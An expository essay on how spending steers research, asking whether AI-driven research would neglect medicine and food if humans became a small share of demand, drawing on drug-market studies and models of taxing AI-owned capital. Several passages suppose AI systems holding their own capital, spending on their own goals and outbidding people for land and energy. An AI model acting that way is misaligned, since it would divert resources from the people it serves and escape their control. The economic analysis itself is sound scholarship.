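# Where AI-driven research will go if humans become a small part of the market

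## How spending steers research

In the economic theory of directed technical change, profit incentives determine which technologies firms improve, as well as how fast technology improves overall. For example, a drug company puts more scientists on a treatment that many people will pay for than on one that few will, because it expects to earn more. Over decades, the available medicines come to reflect who could pay. Much of the same idea has an older name, induced innovation, which means invention in response to changes in prices, scarcity or demand.

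If AI systems come to do most research, and machines and the firms that own them make most purchases, then the human share of demand, the fraction of all spending that pays for human consumption, would be small. Would the share of research effort that goes to medicine, food and housing also shrink, and if so, which policies could prevent that?

Human-facing research produces things people use directly, such as medicines, food, housing and education. Machine-facing research produces things firms buy to build, run or improve machines, such as chips, power supply, robots and AI models. The two categories sometimes overlap. A power station supplies homes as well as data centres, and people want many chips only for the final products they go into, which economists call derived demand.

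### From Hicks to Acemoglu

John Hicks argued in 1932 that when a factor of production such as labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. H. J. Habakkuk applied the idea to history in 1962, claiming that nineteenth-century American industry developed its particular machinery because skilled workers were scarce. Theorists in the 1960s tried to formalise the idea, known as induced innovation. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues that they got stuck on ad hoc rules about the direction of technology, and that the choice of rule determined their results.

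Jacob Schmookler moved attention from the cost of inputs to the size of sales. His *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) has two chapters titled "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market", and he showed that patents rose and fell with investment and sales. The causation may run backwards, though, because good products create their own markets. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2003), Acemoglu and Linn dealt with this problem by using changes in the age of the American population, which no drug company controls. Their early estimate was that a 1 percent larger market brought 4 to 6 percent more new drugs, generics included. Another objection is that research follows what is scientifically possible rather than what will sell. Acemoglu and Linn mention that engineers developed the computer while many leading figures in the field expected a tiny market for it, and that Viagra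 came out of work on hypertension and angina.

The older theories did not include a firm deciding where to put its researchers. Acemoglu added one in a series of papers from 1998 onwards. His idea, directed technical change, is still missing from some models where it would matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which is about AI that improves AI, lists it among the extensions still to make.

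### The market-size effect and the price effect

In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) identifies two forces that steer research. The market-size effect draws research towards products on which more money will be spent, and the price effect draws it towards goods that have become scarce and therefore expensive. The two conflict whenever an input, such as skilled labour, becomes more plentiful. An inventor can then sell technology that complements the input to more users, but what those users produce sells for less.

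Which force wins depends on how easily buyers can switch between goods. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Acemoglu's 2023 version of the model, two sectors, each with its own kind of worker and its own technology, compete for a fixed number of scientists. Write $L_2/L_1$ for the relative supply of the two kinds of worker and $N_2/N_1$ for the relative level of the two technologies. In the simplest case,

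$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} \propto \left(\frac{L_2}{L_1}\right)^{\sigma-1}.$$

If σ is 2, doubling the relative supply of one kind of worker doubles the relative level of the technology they use. If σ is 1/2, the same doubling cuts that level to about 71 percent of what it was, because the price of the sector's output falls so far that inventors leave. If σ is 1, the effects of the larger market and the lower price cancel, and the relative level of technology stays the same.

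History has examples of both. During the American Civil War, the Union Navy cut Britain off from Southern cotton, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. In the study by Hanlon (2015) that Acemoglu reviews, spinning patents then jumped, with no similar rise in weaving or outside textiles. Indian cotton could replace American cotton, so inventors worked on the kind that mills were now using more. After the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, by contrast, plant breeders worked harder on the crops that erosion had hurt most, as the theory predicts when a good is hard to replace.

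Past advances in a field often make the next ones easier, which can amplify a drift of research away from human needs. If δ measures the strength of this path dependence, the exponent becomes $(\sigma-1)/(1-\delta\sigma)$. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, it rises from 0.5 to 2, so the same shift in the market moves technology much further. Once δσ exceeds 1, the model has no stable division of scientists between sectors, and they all end up in one.

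Food and chips are poor substitutes, so if research neglected crops, food would become scarce. Its price would then rise, making better seeds more profitable and drawing research back to crops, but only if hungry people had money to spend on food. Acemoglu's model gives all income to a single representative household, so it cannot represent a case where the people who need food are not the people or firms with the money.

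### How strongly effort responds

A short calculation shows how strong the pull is. Let $z$ be research effort in a field, measured in teams or hours of computing, and suppose it yields $z^{\lambda}$ innovations, with λ between 0 and 1. A value below 1 means diminishing returns, since teams working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same symbol in a model of AI research and calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". With λ = 1/2, doubling effort raises the number of innovations by only 41 percent.

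Let $M$ be the money that buyers will spend in the field. Spending is price times quantity, so $M$ already contains the price effect. Suppose each innovation earns its owner an amount $vM$, proportional to the market, and each unit of effort costs $c$. Firms keep entering until total rewards just cover total costs:

$$z^{\lambda}\,vM = cz.$$

Solving for effort, and then for innovations,

$$z = \left(\frac{vM}{c}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}, \qquad z^{\lambda} = \left(\frac{vM}{c}\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}}.$$

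The elasticity of innovation, ε, is the percentage change in new products when the expected market grows by 1 percent. Here it equals $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The elasticity of research effort is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 1 + ε. It is larger by 1 because when the market grows by 1 percent, firms produce ε percent more innovations and each is worth 1 percent more. The total reward therefore grows by about 1 + ε percent, and firms spend all of it on research.

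Research effort therefore responds more to spending than output does. If λ = 1/2, then ε is 1 and the effort elasticity is 2. In an example economy with 100 research teams and two products, buyers spend $300 billion a year on medicines and $100 billion on chips. Teams move between the two fields until the reward per team, which is proportional to $M/\sqrt{z}$, is the same in both. Because the spending ratio is 3 to 1, teams settle at 9 to 1 in favor of medicines. Spending on chips then rises to $900 billion while spending on medicines stays the same.

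| | Spending, medicines / chips (billion dollars) | Teams, medicines / chips | Innovations, medicines / chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 / 100 | 90 / 10 | 9.5 / 3.2 |
| After | 300 / 900 | 10 / 90 | 3.2 / 9.5 |

Although nobody spends less on medicines, medicine loses eight-ninths of its researchers and two-thirds of its new products because chip makers outbid it for research teams.

This depends heavily on the fixed total of 100 teams. If firms could hire any number of extra teams at the old cost, medicine would keep its 90 teams and chips would grow to 810. Medicine's share of research would still be 10 percent, but the amount of medical research would not have fallen. So whether a smaller share also means less research depends on how much the supply of researchers can grow. The published models differ on this. Acemoglu's model has a fixed stock of scientists, while in Acemoglu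 and Linn's model the research effort on one kind of drug does not depend on the profits from any other.

The Covid-19 pandemic offers some evidence that the total amount of research can grow. Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, found that Covid trials made up as much as half of newly started clinical trials in the early months, yet the number of new trials of all kinds rose by 38 percent in 2020, with little loss to other diseases. But this was a single year during an emergency, and public research institutions ran 70 percent of the Covid trials, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a rival market permanently outbid medicine.

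### Where the formula is too strong, and where it is too kind

The value 1 + ε is better treated as a high estimate than as a law, because it assumes that one innovation does not reduce the earnings of another. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, whoever invents a better drug takes the whole market from the previous leader, so more research shortens the time each leader has to earn from its drug. Research effort then grows roughly in proportion to the market, an elasticity of 1. Agarwal and Gaule measured a lower elasticity across diseases, about 1/2. They suggest that ideas or talent may run short, that managers may dislike large risks, or that governments may bargain harder over the price of a drug that very many people need, which works like a tax on big markets.

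With an effort elasticity of 1/2, the two-product example would start with 63 teams on medicines and end with 37. This loss is serious but much smaller than a fall from 90 to 10.

Motives other than money also steer research. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the research response to Covid was 4 to 26 times what its market size implied, and they point to altruism and reputation as well as government support.

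For very small markets, the formula instead overestimates research. A power law never reaches zero, so it predicts a little research for every need, however poorly funded. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, no firm researches a drug if its market is so small that the expected profit does not cover the cost of waiting for a discovery. If human-facing markets shrank relative to the cost of research, some of them could get no research at all.

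Development can take 15 years, but firms in this model do not start work decades before an expected market appears, because a rival would probably overtake them before the customers arrived.

### Why spending can miss a need

Poverty is the first reason spending doesn't match need. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the market for a drug is proportional to the combined income of the people who want it, so one million patients with incomes of 50,000 dollars make up as large a market as fifty million patients with incomes of 1,000 dollars. *A Window of Opportunity* opens with a remark by Jim Yong Kim, a former president of the World Bank, that of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, only HIV has really good drugs, because only HIV has a market in the United States and Europe.

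A sale can also benefit or harm people who take no part in it. A vaccinated person protects neighbours who pay nothing for the vaccine, and a coal plant harms people who never bought its electricity. Acemoglu calculates how much these effects distort research. If two technologies have equal markups (the margin of price over cost), no path dependence and σ = 2, and one does harm that cancels a fifth of its benefit, the market develops that one, relative to its rival, roughly 56 percent further than would be best. Unequal markups also distort research, towards whatever has the higher markup, and he finds that in medicine this favours cures over prevention. Spending is a crude guide to value even among rich buyers. By Acemoglu's figures, Americans in the 2010s spent about 10 billion dollars a year on antibiotics and more than 30 billion on dietary supplements, for which no well-established study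 shows a benefit.

Private firms also do too little research overall because, once somebody has worked out a drug's formula, others can use it without paying for the discovery. Patents are the usual remedy. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, research on new drugs stops if imitation becomes cheap enough compared with invention and imitators can still share in the profits.

### Push and pull

Governments and charities have two broad ways to fill these gaps. Push funding is money paid in advance for research, such as grants and contracts. A pull incentive is money or a privilege promised for a successful result, such as a prize, a purchase commitment or a longer period of exclusive sales.

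In the formula above, push lowers the cost $c$ that a firm bears and pull raises the market $M$. Only their ratio matters, so a grant that covers half the cost of research has the same effect on effort as a purchase fund that doubles the market. In practice, a push funder chooses the projects and bears the loss if they fail, whereas a pull incentive leaves both the choice and the risk to firms, which have to believe that the money will still be there in ten years. Agarwal and Gaule think economists have relied too heavily on pull, because if effort rises only with something like the square root of the market, enlarging an already large market adds rather little research.

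### A separate question: does AI replace workers?

A better-known argument about the direction of AI concerns jobs. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish automation, which moves tasks from people to machines, from innovation that creates new tasks for people. They worry most about "so-so" automation, which is good enough for firms to adopt but raises productivity little, so workers lose tasks and get little in return. They think a better kind of AI might be software that works out how each pupil learns, which would give schools a reason to hire more teachers.

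Acemoglu and Restrepo see several reasons why the market might fund the wrong kind of AI. Tax systems subsidise equipment and tax employment, researchers crowd into whichever approach is already ahead, and the technology industry admires automation for its own sake. They admit that they have no definitive evidence that this is happening. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) restate the case using five categories of technology, and conclude that only the category that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers.

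That debate is about how people and machines divide the work. Whether research is human-facing depends on what the work is for, so a technology can replace human skill and still serve a human need. Measuring blood glucose once took expertise, but automation made it cheap and nearly effortless for people with diabetes, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson point out. Their list of pro-worker tools includes an assistant for electricians. If the electricians spend their days wiring data centres, the tool helps workers but its output goes to machines. The same distinction applies to policy. A cut in payroll taxes makes hiring more attractive but does nothing for the market in malaria drugs, while a prize for a malaria drug pays out whether a chemist or an AI system finds it.

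The two questions are connected through wages, because most people buy things with what they earn. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article on his work with Joseph Stiglitz, Anton Korinek warns that if machines can do more and more jobs cheaply, the cost of the machines will set wages, which could eventually fall below subsistence. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering technology in workers' favour becomes more valuable as labour starts to lose its worth, but less valuable once that loss passes a critical threshold, after which redistributing income does more good. Any steering that is still worthwhile then aims more at human well-being and less at making workers productive.

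## How humans could become a small share of demand

Even if machines do the work, people may still buy medicine. Discussions of AI and the economy often conflate four different changes: the population falls, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) falls, a few people come to hold most of the wealth, and output stops going to human consumption. Only the last makes the human share of demand small by definition.

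A falling population means fewer customers, but the market doesn't shrink if their incomes rise enough to compensate. Their share of demand shrinks only if somebody or something else spends more. Concentrated wealth mainly changes what people buy. A billionaire needs no more insulin than anyone else, so when money moves from a million households to one owner, spending shifts from insulin to private jets. Much of the money is also invested in shares and data centres instead of being spent on consumption.

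### Why owners still count as customers

Economists who model full automation mostly expect the labour share to collapse. In *We Won't be Missed*, which describes a world where computing can do all economically valuable work, labour's share of GDP converges to zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) attributes this to "artificial labour", AI that does a worker's tasks but that people can own, copy and accumulate like any other capital. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider a shorter horizon in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. They attach no probability to this scenario, and in their modest one AI adds only 1.6 percent to GDP by 2030.

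The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, whose personal spending is also human demand. In a widely read scenario, the research firm Citrini still predicted a recession, because laid-off office workers would stop spending. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas worked out what it would take for the economy to shrink. He explained on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the owners would have to reach a hard limit on what they want to buy and also decline to invest the money left over. He considers this very unlikely, since it would mean that nobody wanted to build more data centres just when they had become extraordinarily productive.

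Even if owners keep the economy growing by building data centres, the human share of demand falls, because investment takes up part of the spending that consumption used to make up. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes this effect by assuming, as Nicholas Kaldor and Luigi Pasinetti did in the mid-twentieth century, that people consume most of their labour income and little of their capital income. Suppose, for illustration, that they consume 90 percent of their labour income and 40 percent of their capital income. With a labour share of 60 percent, consumption is 70 percent of income. With a labour share of 45 percent, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, it is 62.5 percent, and with no labour income at all it is still 40 percent. Human consumption would therefore remain a large part of demand even if all wages disappeared, unless the owners also saved far more than they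 do now.

### Chips that people want indirectly

Many purchases of machines also trace back to a person. If a company buys chips to run a chatbot that households pay for, its demand for chips is derived demand, because it depends on household demand for the chatbot. A data centre counts as investment in the year a company builds it, but the company expects customers later, so a rising investment share may only mean that consumption will rise later. Purchases have no human customer at the end of the chain only if an owner reinvests forever or a machine spends on purposes of its own.

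Even so, derived demand, meaning demand for the inputs to other products, draws research towards machines. Chip designers respond to chip sales, whoever the final customer is. When a patient buys a drug that an AI system discovered, part of the price pays for computing, which rewards research on chips. Research that serves machines could therefore become very large while nearly all final demand still came from humans. This would be a milder problem than the one in the forecast, because better chips would make the drug cheaper to discover.

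Demand for computing seems to have changed recently. For decades, chips became cheaper so fast that computing's share of the economy fell, even as the number of transistors grew perhaps a trillionfold. Patel pointed out on his podcast that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though there are now better chips and far more computing power in the world. For now, new uses for computing are appearing faster than new supply.

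### What the national accounts show

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts American consumer spending at about 70 percent of GDP and describes that share as fairly stable. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses a figure of about two-thirds. The rest is investment, government purchases and net exports.

The evidence on pay is less settled. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of US GDP as stable at around 60 percent for over a century, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that workers' share of US income had fallen to its lowest level on record, while profit margins kept reaching new highs. Some economists doubt that there has been a long-term decline. On the podcast, Imas mentioned a paper that found no fall in the labour share when accounting rules are held constant.

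Consumption figures do not yet show machines displacing people as customers, but they are an imperfect measure of the human share of demand. They understate it by leaving out government spending on schools and hospitals, which serves people, and the building of new homes, which counts as investment. They can also overstate it, because GDP leaves out what firms buy and use up in production, such as AI services for their own offices, to avoid counting the same value twice. A chip designer still earns money from those sales. The figures also don't show which people are doing the consuming.

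A change in the law could even make GDP figures useless for measuring humans' share of demand. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, noted on the podcast that GDP counts only final consumption and investment. If the law recognised a machine as a person that owned itself, its electricity would no longer be a business cost and could count as personal consumption. Consumer spending might then stay at 70 percent of GDP while humans accounted for a small part of that spending.

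### Output that never reaches people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose economic power. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, through stock or government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy, until almost all activity consists of running and expanding AI. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans use.

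Under relative disempowerment, spending on medicine can keep growing, and medical research shrinks only if other buyers outbid medical buyers for a limited supply of researchers or computing, as in the two-product example in the section "How spending steers research". Under absolute disempowerment, the medical market shrinks, so more researchers would not help.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI agents produce output but also use up resources, and people can consume only what is left. If the agents' resource use grows faster than productivity, the amount left for people shrinks while measured output booms, which the paper calls a "Hollow Economy". If productivity grows faster, the agents' output covers the resources they use, and human consumption rises a great deal.

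*Some Simple Economics of AGI* doesn't explain why anyone would run an economy for the benefit of its machines. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives selection as the reason. Firms that reinvest everything outgrow firms that pay people, so eventually the only demand left is firms' investment, which "would serve no purpose". Profits paid out to humans would be an anomaly that competition tends to remove. But a shareholder in a firm that never pays a dividend still owns a growing claim on it and can sell shares to pay for a hospital stay. Reinvestment therefore postpones human consumption without transferring ownership to anyone else.

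A model John von Neumann developed in the 1930s helps show what else is needed for humans to become a small share of demand. In his model, goods are used only to produce more goods. Workers get what they need to keep working, and owners reinvest everything else, so the economy grows as fast as it can and the interest rate equals the growth rate. Replacing the workers with robots and their food with electricity gives a closed machine economy. If human investors in this economy earn the same interest as everyone else but spend 4 percent of their wealth each year, their wealth grows 4 percentage points more slowly than the economy. Their share of total wealth then halves about every 17 years and is below 2 percent after a century. If they spend only 1 percent a year, their share halves about every 70 years.

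These investors still get richer. If interest is 20 percent, their wealth grows by about 16 percent a year while their share of the economy shrinks, so their disempowerment is purely relative. The result also requires someone else to own the rest of the economy and spend nothing on human consumption. If humans own all the machines, they continue to own the whole economy, and their spending only slows its growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. People remain the owners as long as human-owned companies collect the proceeds of AI. If AI comes to hold its own capital, a human economy continues alongside a fast-growing machine economy, and the human share of the total gradually vanishes. Inequality among humans might even decline in that case, because the largest fortunes would no longer belong to people.

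### Who will own the machines

AI systems cannot legally own property today, so the more immediate possibility is that wealth goes to human owners who consume very little of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast's host, argues that full automation would concentrate income to an unprecedented degree. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest recorded for any country (0.63, in South Africa in 2014). In practice, people hold different mixes. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, which does little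 to produce AI, and 42 percent of Americans own no shares.

The people who save the most then gain a growing share of wealth. At present, when rich people accumulate capital, each machine has fewer workers to operate it, so returns fall and wages rise. This limit on inequality disappears once machines can operate themselves. Trammell argued on Patel's podcast that a person who never tires of accumulating will end up with most of the wealth, and that person's preferences will then decide what the economy produces. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could take his fortune out of Meta as dividends and spend it but leaves most of it there to build more data centres. A few such people could push human consumption close to zero as a share of demand, even though humans would own everything.

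Imas replied that most rich people have eventually bought things or built libraries, since they want others to admire them. If they grew tired of capital, its returns would fall and spending would look more attractive. Great fortunes have also tended to break up when heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away. These are good reasons to doubt that a handful of savers took over past economies, but they are less reassuring about a future in which AI manages the heirs' money or the owners live much longer.

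In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that machines could do everything and yet remain under human control, with property law as people understood it in 2025. He thinks uncontrolled AI is the more realistic danger, and that ideas about property would change a lot in a world of real abundance. If he is right, calculations about shareholdings a century from now are little help in predicting who will be buying.

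Governments could spread ownership deliberately. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens:

- A universal basic income pays everyone cash, and citizens influence firms only through their votes.
- A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on citizens' behalf.
- Universal basic capital gives people shares of their own, so they receive dividends even if the firm moves abroad.
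- At the far end, each citizen could also hold a switch that shuts down some of the machines, much as workers can now withhold their labour.

All of these give money to people who want ordinary medicines and food, but they differ in how likely the money is to continue once governments no longer need people's work. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support the elderly and the disabled, whose labour has little market value, so support could continue. Imas thinks a tax on AI companies would discourage investment, so he favours a sovereign wealth fund, which would sustain demand without that effect.

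### Taxing capital that belongs to AI

Korinek and Lockwood ask how a government could raise money as the economy moves through two stages. In the first, labour loses its importance but people remain the main consumers. The most that wage taxes can raise, as a share of output, then falls towards zero along with labour's share of income. Consumption taxes replace them as the main source of revenue, since capital owners pay them whenever they spend on themselves. Redistribution in this stage changes which people do the buying, and therefore which diseases are profitable to treat, but the buyers are still human.

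In the second stage AI systems absorb much of the output themselves, and a tax on human consumption cannot reach it. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which one AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it starts with capital $K_t$, which becomes $AK_t$, counting both new output and the capital that has not worn out. The AI spends a fraction $1-\gamma$ on its own goals, where γ measures its patience. The government takes a share τ of what remains and gives it to people, who consume $\tau\gamma AK_t$. The rest becomes next year's capital:

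$$K_{t+1} = (1-\tau)\,\gamma A K_t.$$

The government's problem resembles that of a forester deciding how much timber to cut. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. If people value consumption logarithmically, so that each 1 percent increase is worth the same to rich and poor, and count next year's well-being at a fraction β of this year's, the best tax is

$$\tau^{*} = 1-\beta.$$

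With β at 0.96, the tax is 4 percent, the rate at which people discount the future. The machines' productivity and the AI's goals don't affect this rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so extra consumption is worth less to them, and the two effects cancel exactly. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years, and capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate is about 11 percent.

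A 4 percent tax applies to the whole capital stock, not only to the year's profits, so it takes much more than 4 percent of net output. Suppose the AI is just as patient as people, so that γ is also 0.96, and growth before tax is again 20 percent. For every 100 units of capital, the economy then produces 25 new units a year after replacing what has worn out. A 4 percent tax gives people 4.8 of them, or 19 percent. The AI spends 5 on its own goals, and the remaining 15.2 add to the capital stock. At the 11 percent rate, people get about half of net output, and growth falls from 15 to 7 percent a year. Without the tax they would get nothing, so the human share of demand in this economy depends almost entirely on the tax rate.

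It also depends on a government able and willing to collect the tax. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent their citizens. Korinek and Lockwood assume a planner who values only human welfare, so their model does not address why a state would continue to do so. They suggest an easier route if the AI shares human aims. A non-profit operator could then spend 4 percent of its resources on people each year and reinvest the rest, without any tax.

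### New goods or human company

What rich people will want when machines can make everything also affects the human share of demand, and it affects research more directly. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell starts with an argument that spending will flow to human performers and craftspeople. Let $K$ be the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ the quantity of human-made ones, and let people's satisfaction be

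$$u = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}).$$

Machine-made goods matter ten times as much as human-made goods here, but people can have enough of them. If $L$ stays at 1, people spend 9 percent of their money on human-made goods when $K$ is 1, 52 percent when $K$ is 5, and 99 percent when $K$ is 10.

Trammell thinks this will probably not happen, because machines will keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would get their fill of horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the formula, new goods raise the ceiling of 10. Trammell's version is $N(1-e^{-K/N})$, where research raises the ceiling, $N$. If $N$ grows in step with $K$ and both start at 1, the share of spending on human-made goods falls from 50 percent to 9 percent when they reach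 10 and to 1 percent when they reach 100.

Because ideas are the scarce good, the price effect may then push the share of resources going to research towards 100 percent. More of the old goods cannot make up for a lack of new ones, and new ideas become harder to find. If doubling the research budget less than doubles the range of goods, keeping that range in balance with the quantity of goods takes an ever larger part of the economy.

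In this account, people still buy the new goods, and the satisfaction in the formula is theirs. A research share near 100 percent would therefore mean an enormous amount of research into goods for people. Some of it would aim at longer life, which Trammell lists among the things people may never have enough of. He also lists contests, such as armaments, hacking and lawsuits, where spending rises because rivals spend, and the wish to own more than anyone else. Human owners' spending would drive research for these, but that research would do little for human needs.

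In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives more weight to human-made goods. He expects spending in rich countries to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and craft, where customers pay partly for a person's presence. In an experiment with real bids for art prints, making a print the only copy raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. The top fifth of American households by income spend 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap is much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. Thompson agrees that "humans want humans" and expects AI-generated art to make human art more valuable.

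Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that comparing rich and poor people at one moment holds the list of available goods fixed. Rich people have spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages, he wrote, and societies have become hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending on performers is still close to zero. The art experiment has the same limitation, since bidders could choose only between prints, not goods yet to be invented. This doesn't refute Imas's main claim, which is only that labour's share will not fall to zero, though he allows that it may fall. Teaching and nursing are also much bigger than the performing arts, and Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in relational jobs.

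Workers would do better in Imas's future, but human-facing research might do better in Trammell's. Spending on a teacher's attention or a live concert is human demand, but it gives inventors little to sell because customers are paying for something no invention replaces, whereas the money people spend on new machine-made goods goes to whoever invents the next one.

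## Ageing, insurance and new drugs in rich countries

Prescription drugs are the market in which economists have most closely measured how strongly invention follows spending. Regulators keep a record of every new drug. Many drugs mainly serve patients of a certain age, so their markets can grow or shrink simply because a large generation gets older.

### The baby boomers as an experiment

Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers, the large generation born after the Second World War. They sorted the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000 into 33 categories, such as antibiotics and contraceptives, and worked out how much each age group could be expected to spend on each category. Their measure of the potential market for category $c$ in period $t$ is

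$$M_{ct} = \sum_a u_{ca}\, i_{at},$$

where $i_{at}$ is the total income of age group $a$ and $u_{ca}$ is the share of its income that the group spends on the category. The spending shares come from household surveys of 1996 to 1998 and stay fixed throughout, so $M$ changes only when the incomes of the age groups change. A successful drug therefore can't appear to have enlarged its own market.

Suppose people under 30 spend 0.1 percent of their income on one category of drug, and people aged 30 to 60 spend 0.4 percent. If the younger group's income falls from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion while the older group's rises from $3 trillion to $4 trillion, the potential market grows 25 percent, from $14 billion to $17.5 billion. Acemoglu and Linn found that categories whose potential markets grew faster than the rest also gained more new drugs. As the baby boomers reached middle age, approvals shifted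 from drugs that young people use towards drugs that middle-aged people use.

The estimated size of the response depends on what counts as a new drug, and it changed across the paper's three versions. The table shows the percentage increase in new drugs when the potential market grows by 1 percent.

| Version | All new drugs, including generics | Non-generic drugs | Drugs with a new active ingredient |
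|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, October 2003 | 4 to 6 | positive, but smaller than for generics | not reported |
| Draft, January 2004 | 7 to 10 | 5 | not reported |
| Published article, August 2004 | 6 | 4 | 4 to 6 |

Generics are copies of existing drugs, so only the last two columns measure innovation. The January draft's 5 percent figure relates approvals to market size five years later, because current market size had no statistically clear effect on non-generic drugs in that version.

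The published result holds when Acemoglu and Linn control for public research funding and for how many drugs each category gained in the previous period. But weighting every category equally instead of by sales lowers the estimate for non-generic drugs from 3.8 to 1.8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out antibiotics has much the same effect.

A response of 4 percent is surprisingly large, partly because $M$ measures the potential market rather than the actual one. Between 1980 and 2000, actual use of the drugs in a category rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in its potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual use. But people may have used more drugs because better ones had appeared. If so, the comparison with actual use understates how strongly companies responded to the ageing of their customers.

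These estimates also describe how new drugs divide between categories rather than the total number. When Acemoglu and Linn stop adjusting for changes common to all categories, the response of non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 percent to 0.22 percent. Other trends affect the lower figure, so it is only suggestive, but it fits with growing categories gaining drugs partly at the expense of others. A chemist can move from antibiotics to heart drugs far more easily than to chip design. But computing time can move easily between medicine and chip design, so if AI systems do the research, the split between those two fields might respond to spending as sharply as the split between drug categories does.

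Companies also seem to respond to market changes before they happen. Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients responded somewhat more to the market five years ahead than to the current one. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, Acemoglu and Linn conclude that research responds to expected changes 10 to 20 years in advance. If companies came to expect fewer paying patients, research could decline long before sales did.

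### A much weaker response in global data

In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) found that a market 10 percent larger brings only 2.3 percent more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23. They used sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient, known as new chemical entities. For each class of drugs, they estimated what the new ones would earn over about 20 years. Because new drugs also create sales, they used only the part of those earnings predicted by population, deaths from disease and national income.

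The figure of 0.23 is an average of separate estimates for broad classes of drugs. When Dubois and colleagues assume that all classes respond equally, their preferred estimate is 0.10, and across all their methods the estimates range from 0.03 to 0.32. So 0.23 isn't a cautious figure among their estimates.

With an elasticity of 0.23, one more drug requires about 4.3 times (1/0.23) the revenue of an average drug. Dubois and colleagues put this at $2.5 billion over the drug's life, equivalent to $203 million a year for 20 years. As a plausibility check, they use estimates that a new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop, including the cost of failures. If making and marketing the drug take half of its revenue, it needs to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even, a little less than the $2.5 billion they estimate.

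They also offer a model of why the number of new drugs grows less than proportionately with the market. Each drug suits some patients better than others, and companies keep entering until the last one just covers its costs. If the number of patients doubles, the number of drugs rises by only 41 percent, because rival drugs push prices down. Revenue also rises by 41 percent, so the number of drugs keeps pace with revenue. The model can explain an elasticity as low as 0.23 only if the cost of developing a drug rises as the market grows. That could happen because companies spend more on improving each drug, or because they have already made the easy discoveries.

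The estimate is far below Acemoglu and Linn's 4 percent, probably mostly because the two studies measure the market differently. Dubois and colleagues relate new drugs to actual revenue, and Acemoglu and Linn's result falls from 4 percent to about 1 percent when converted to actual use. Generics explain little of the gap, because the published 4 percent already excludes them and drugs with new active ingredients respond at least as strongly. Geography by itself also seems to matter little, since Acemoglu and Linn got 3.3 percent when they added the populations of western Europe and Japan. But foreign prices could matter, because Dubois and colleagues count what foreign buyers actually paid, and margins are usually higher in the United States.

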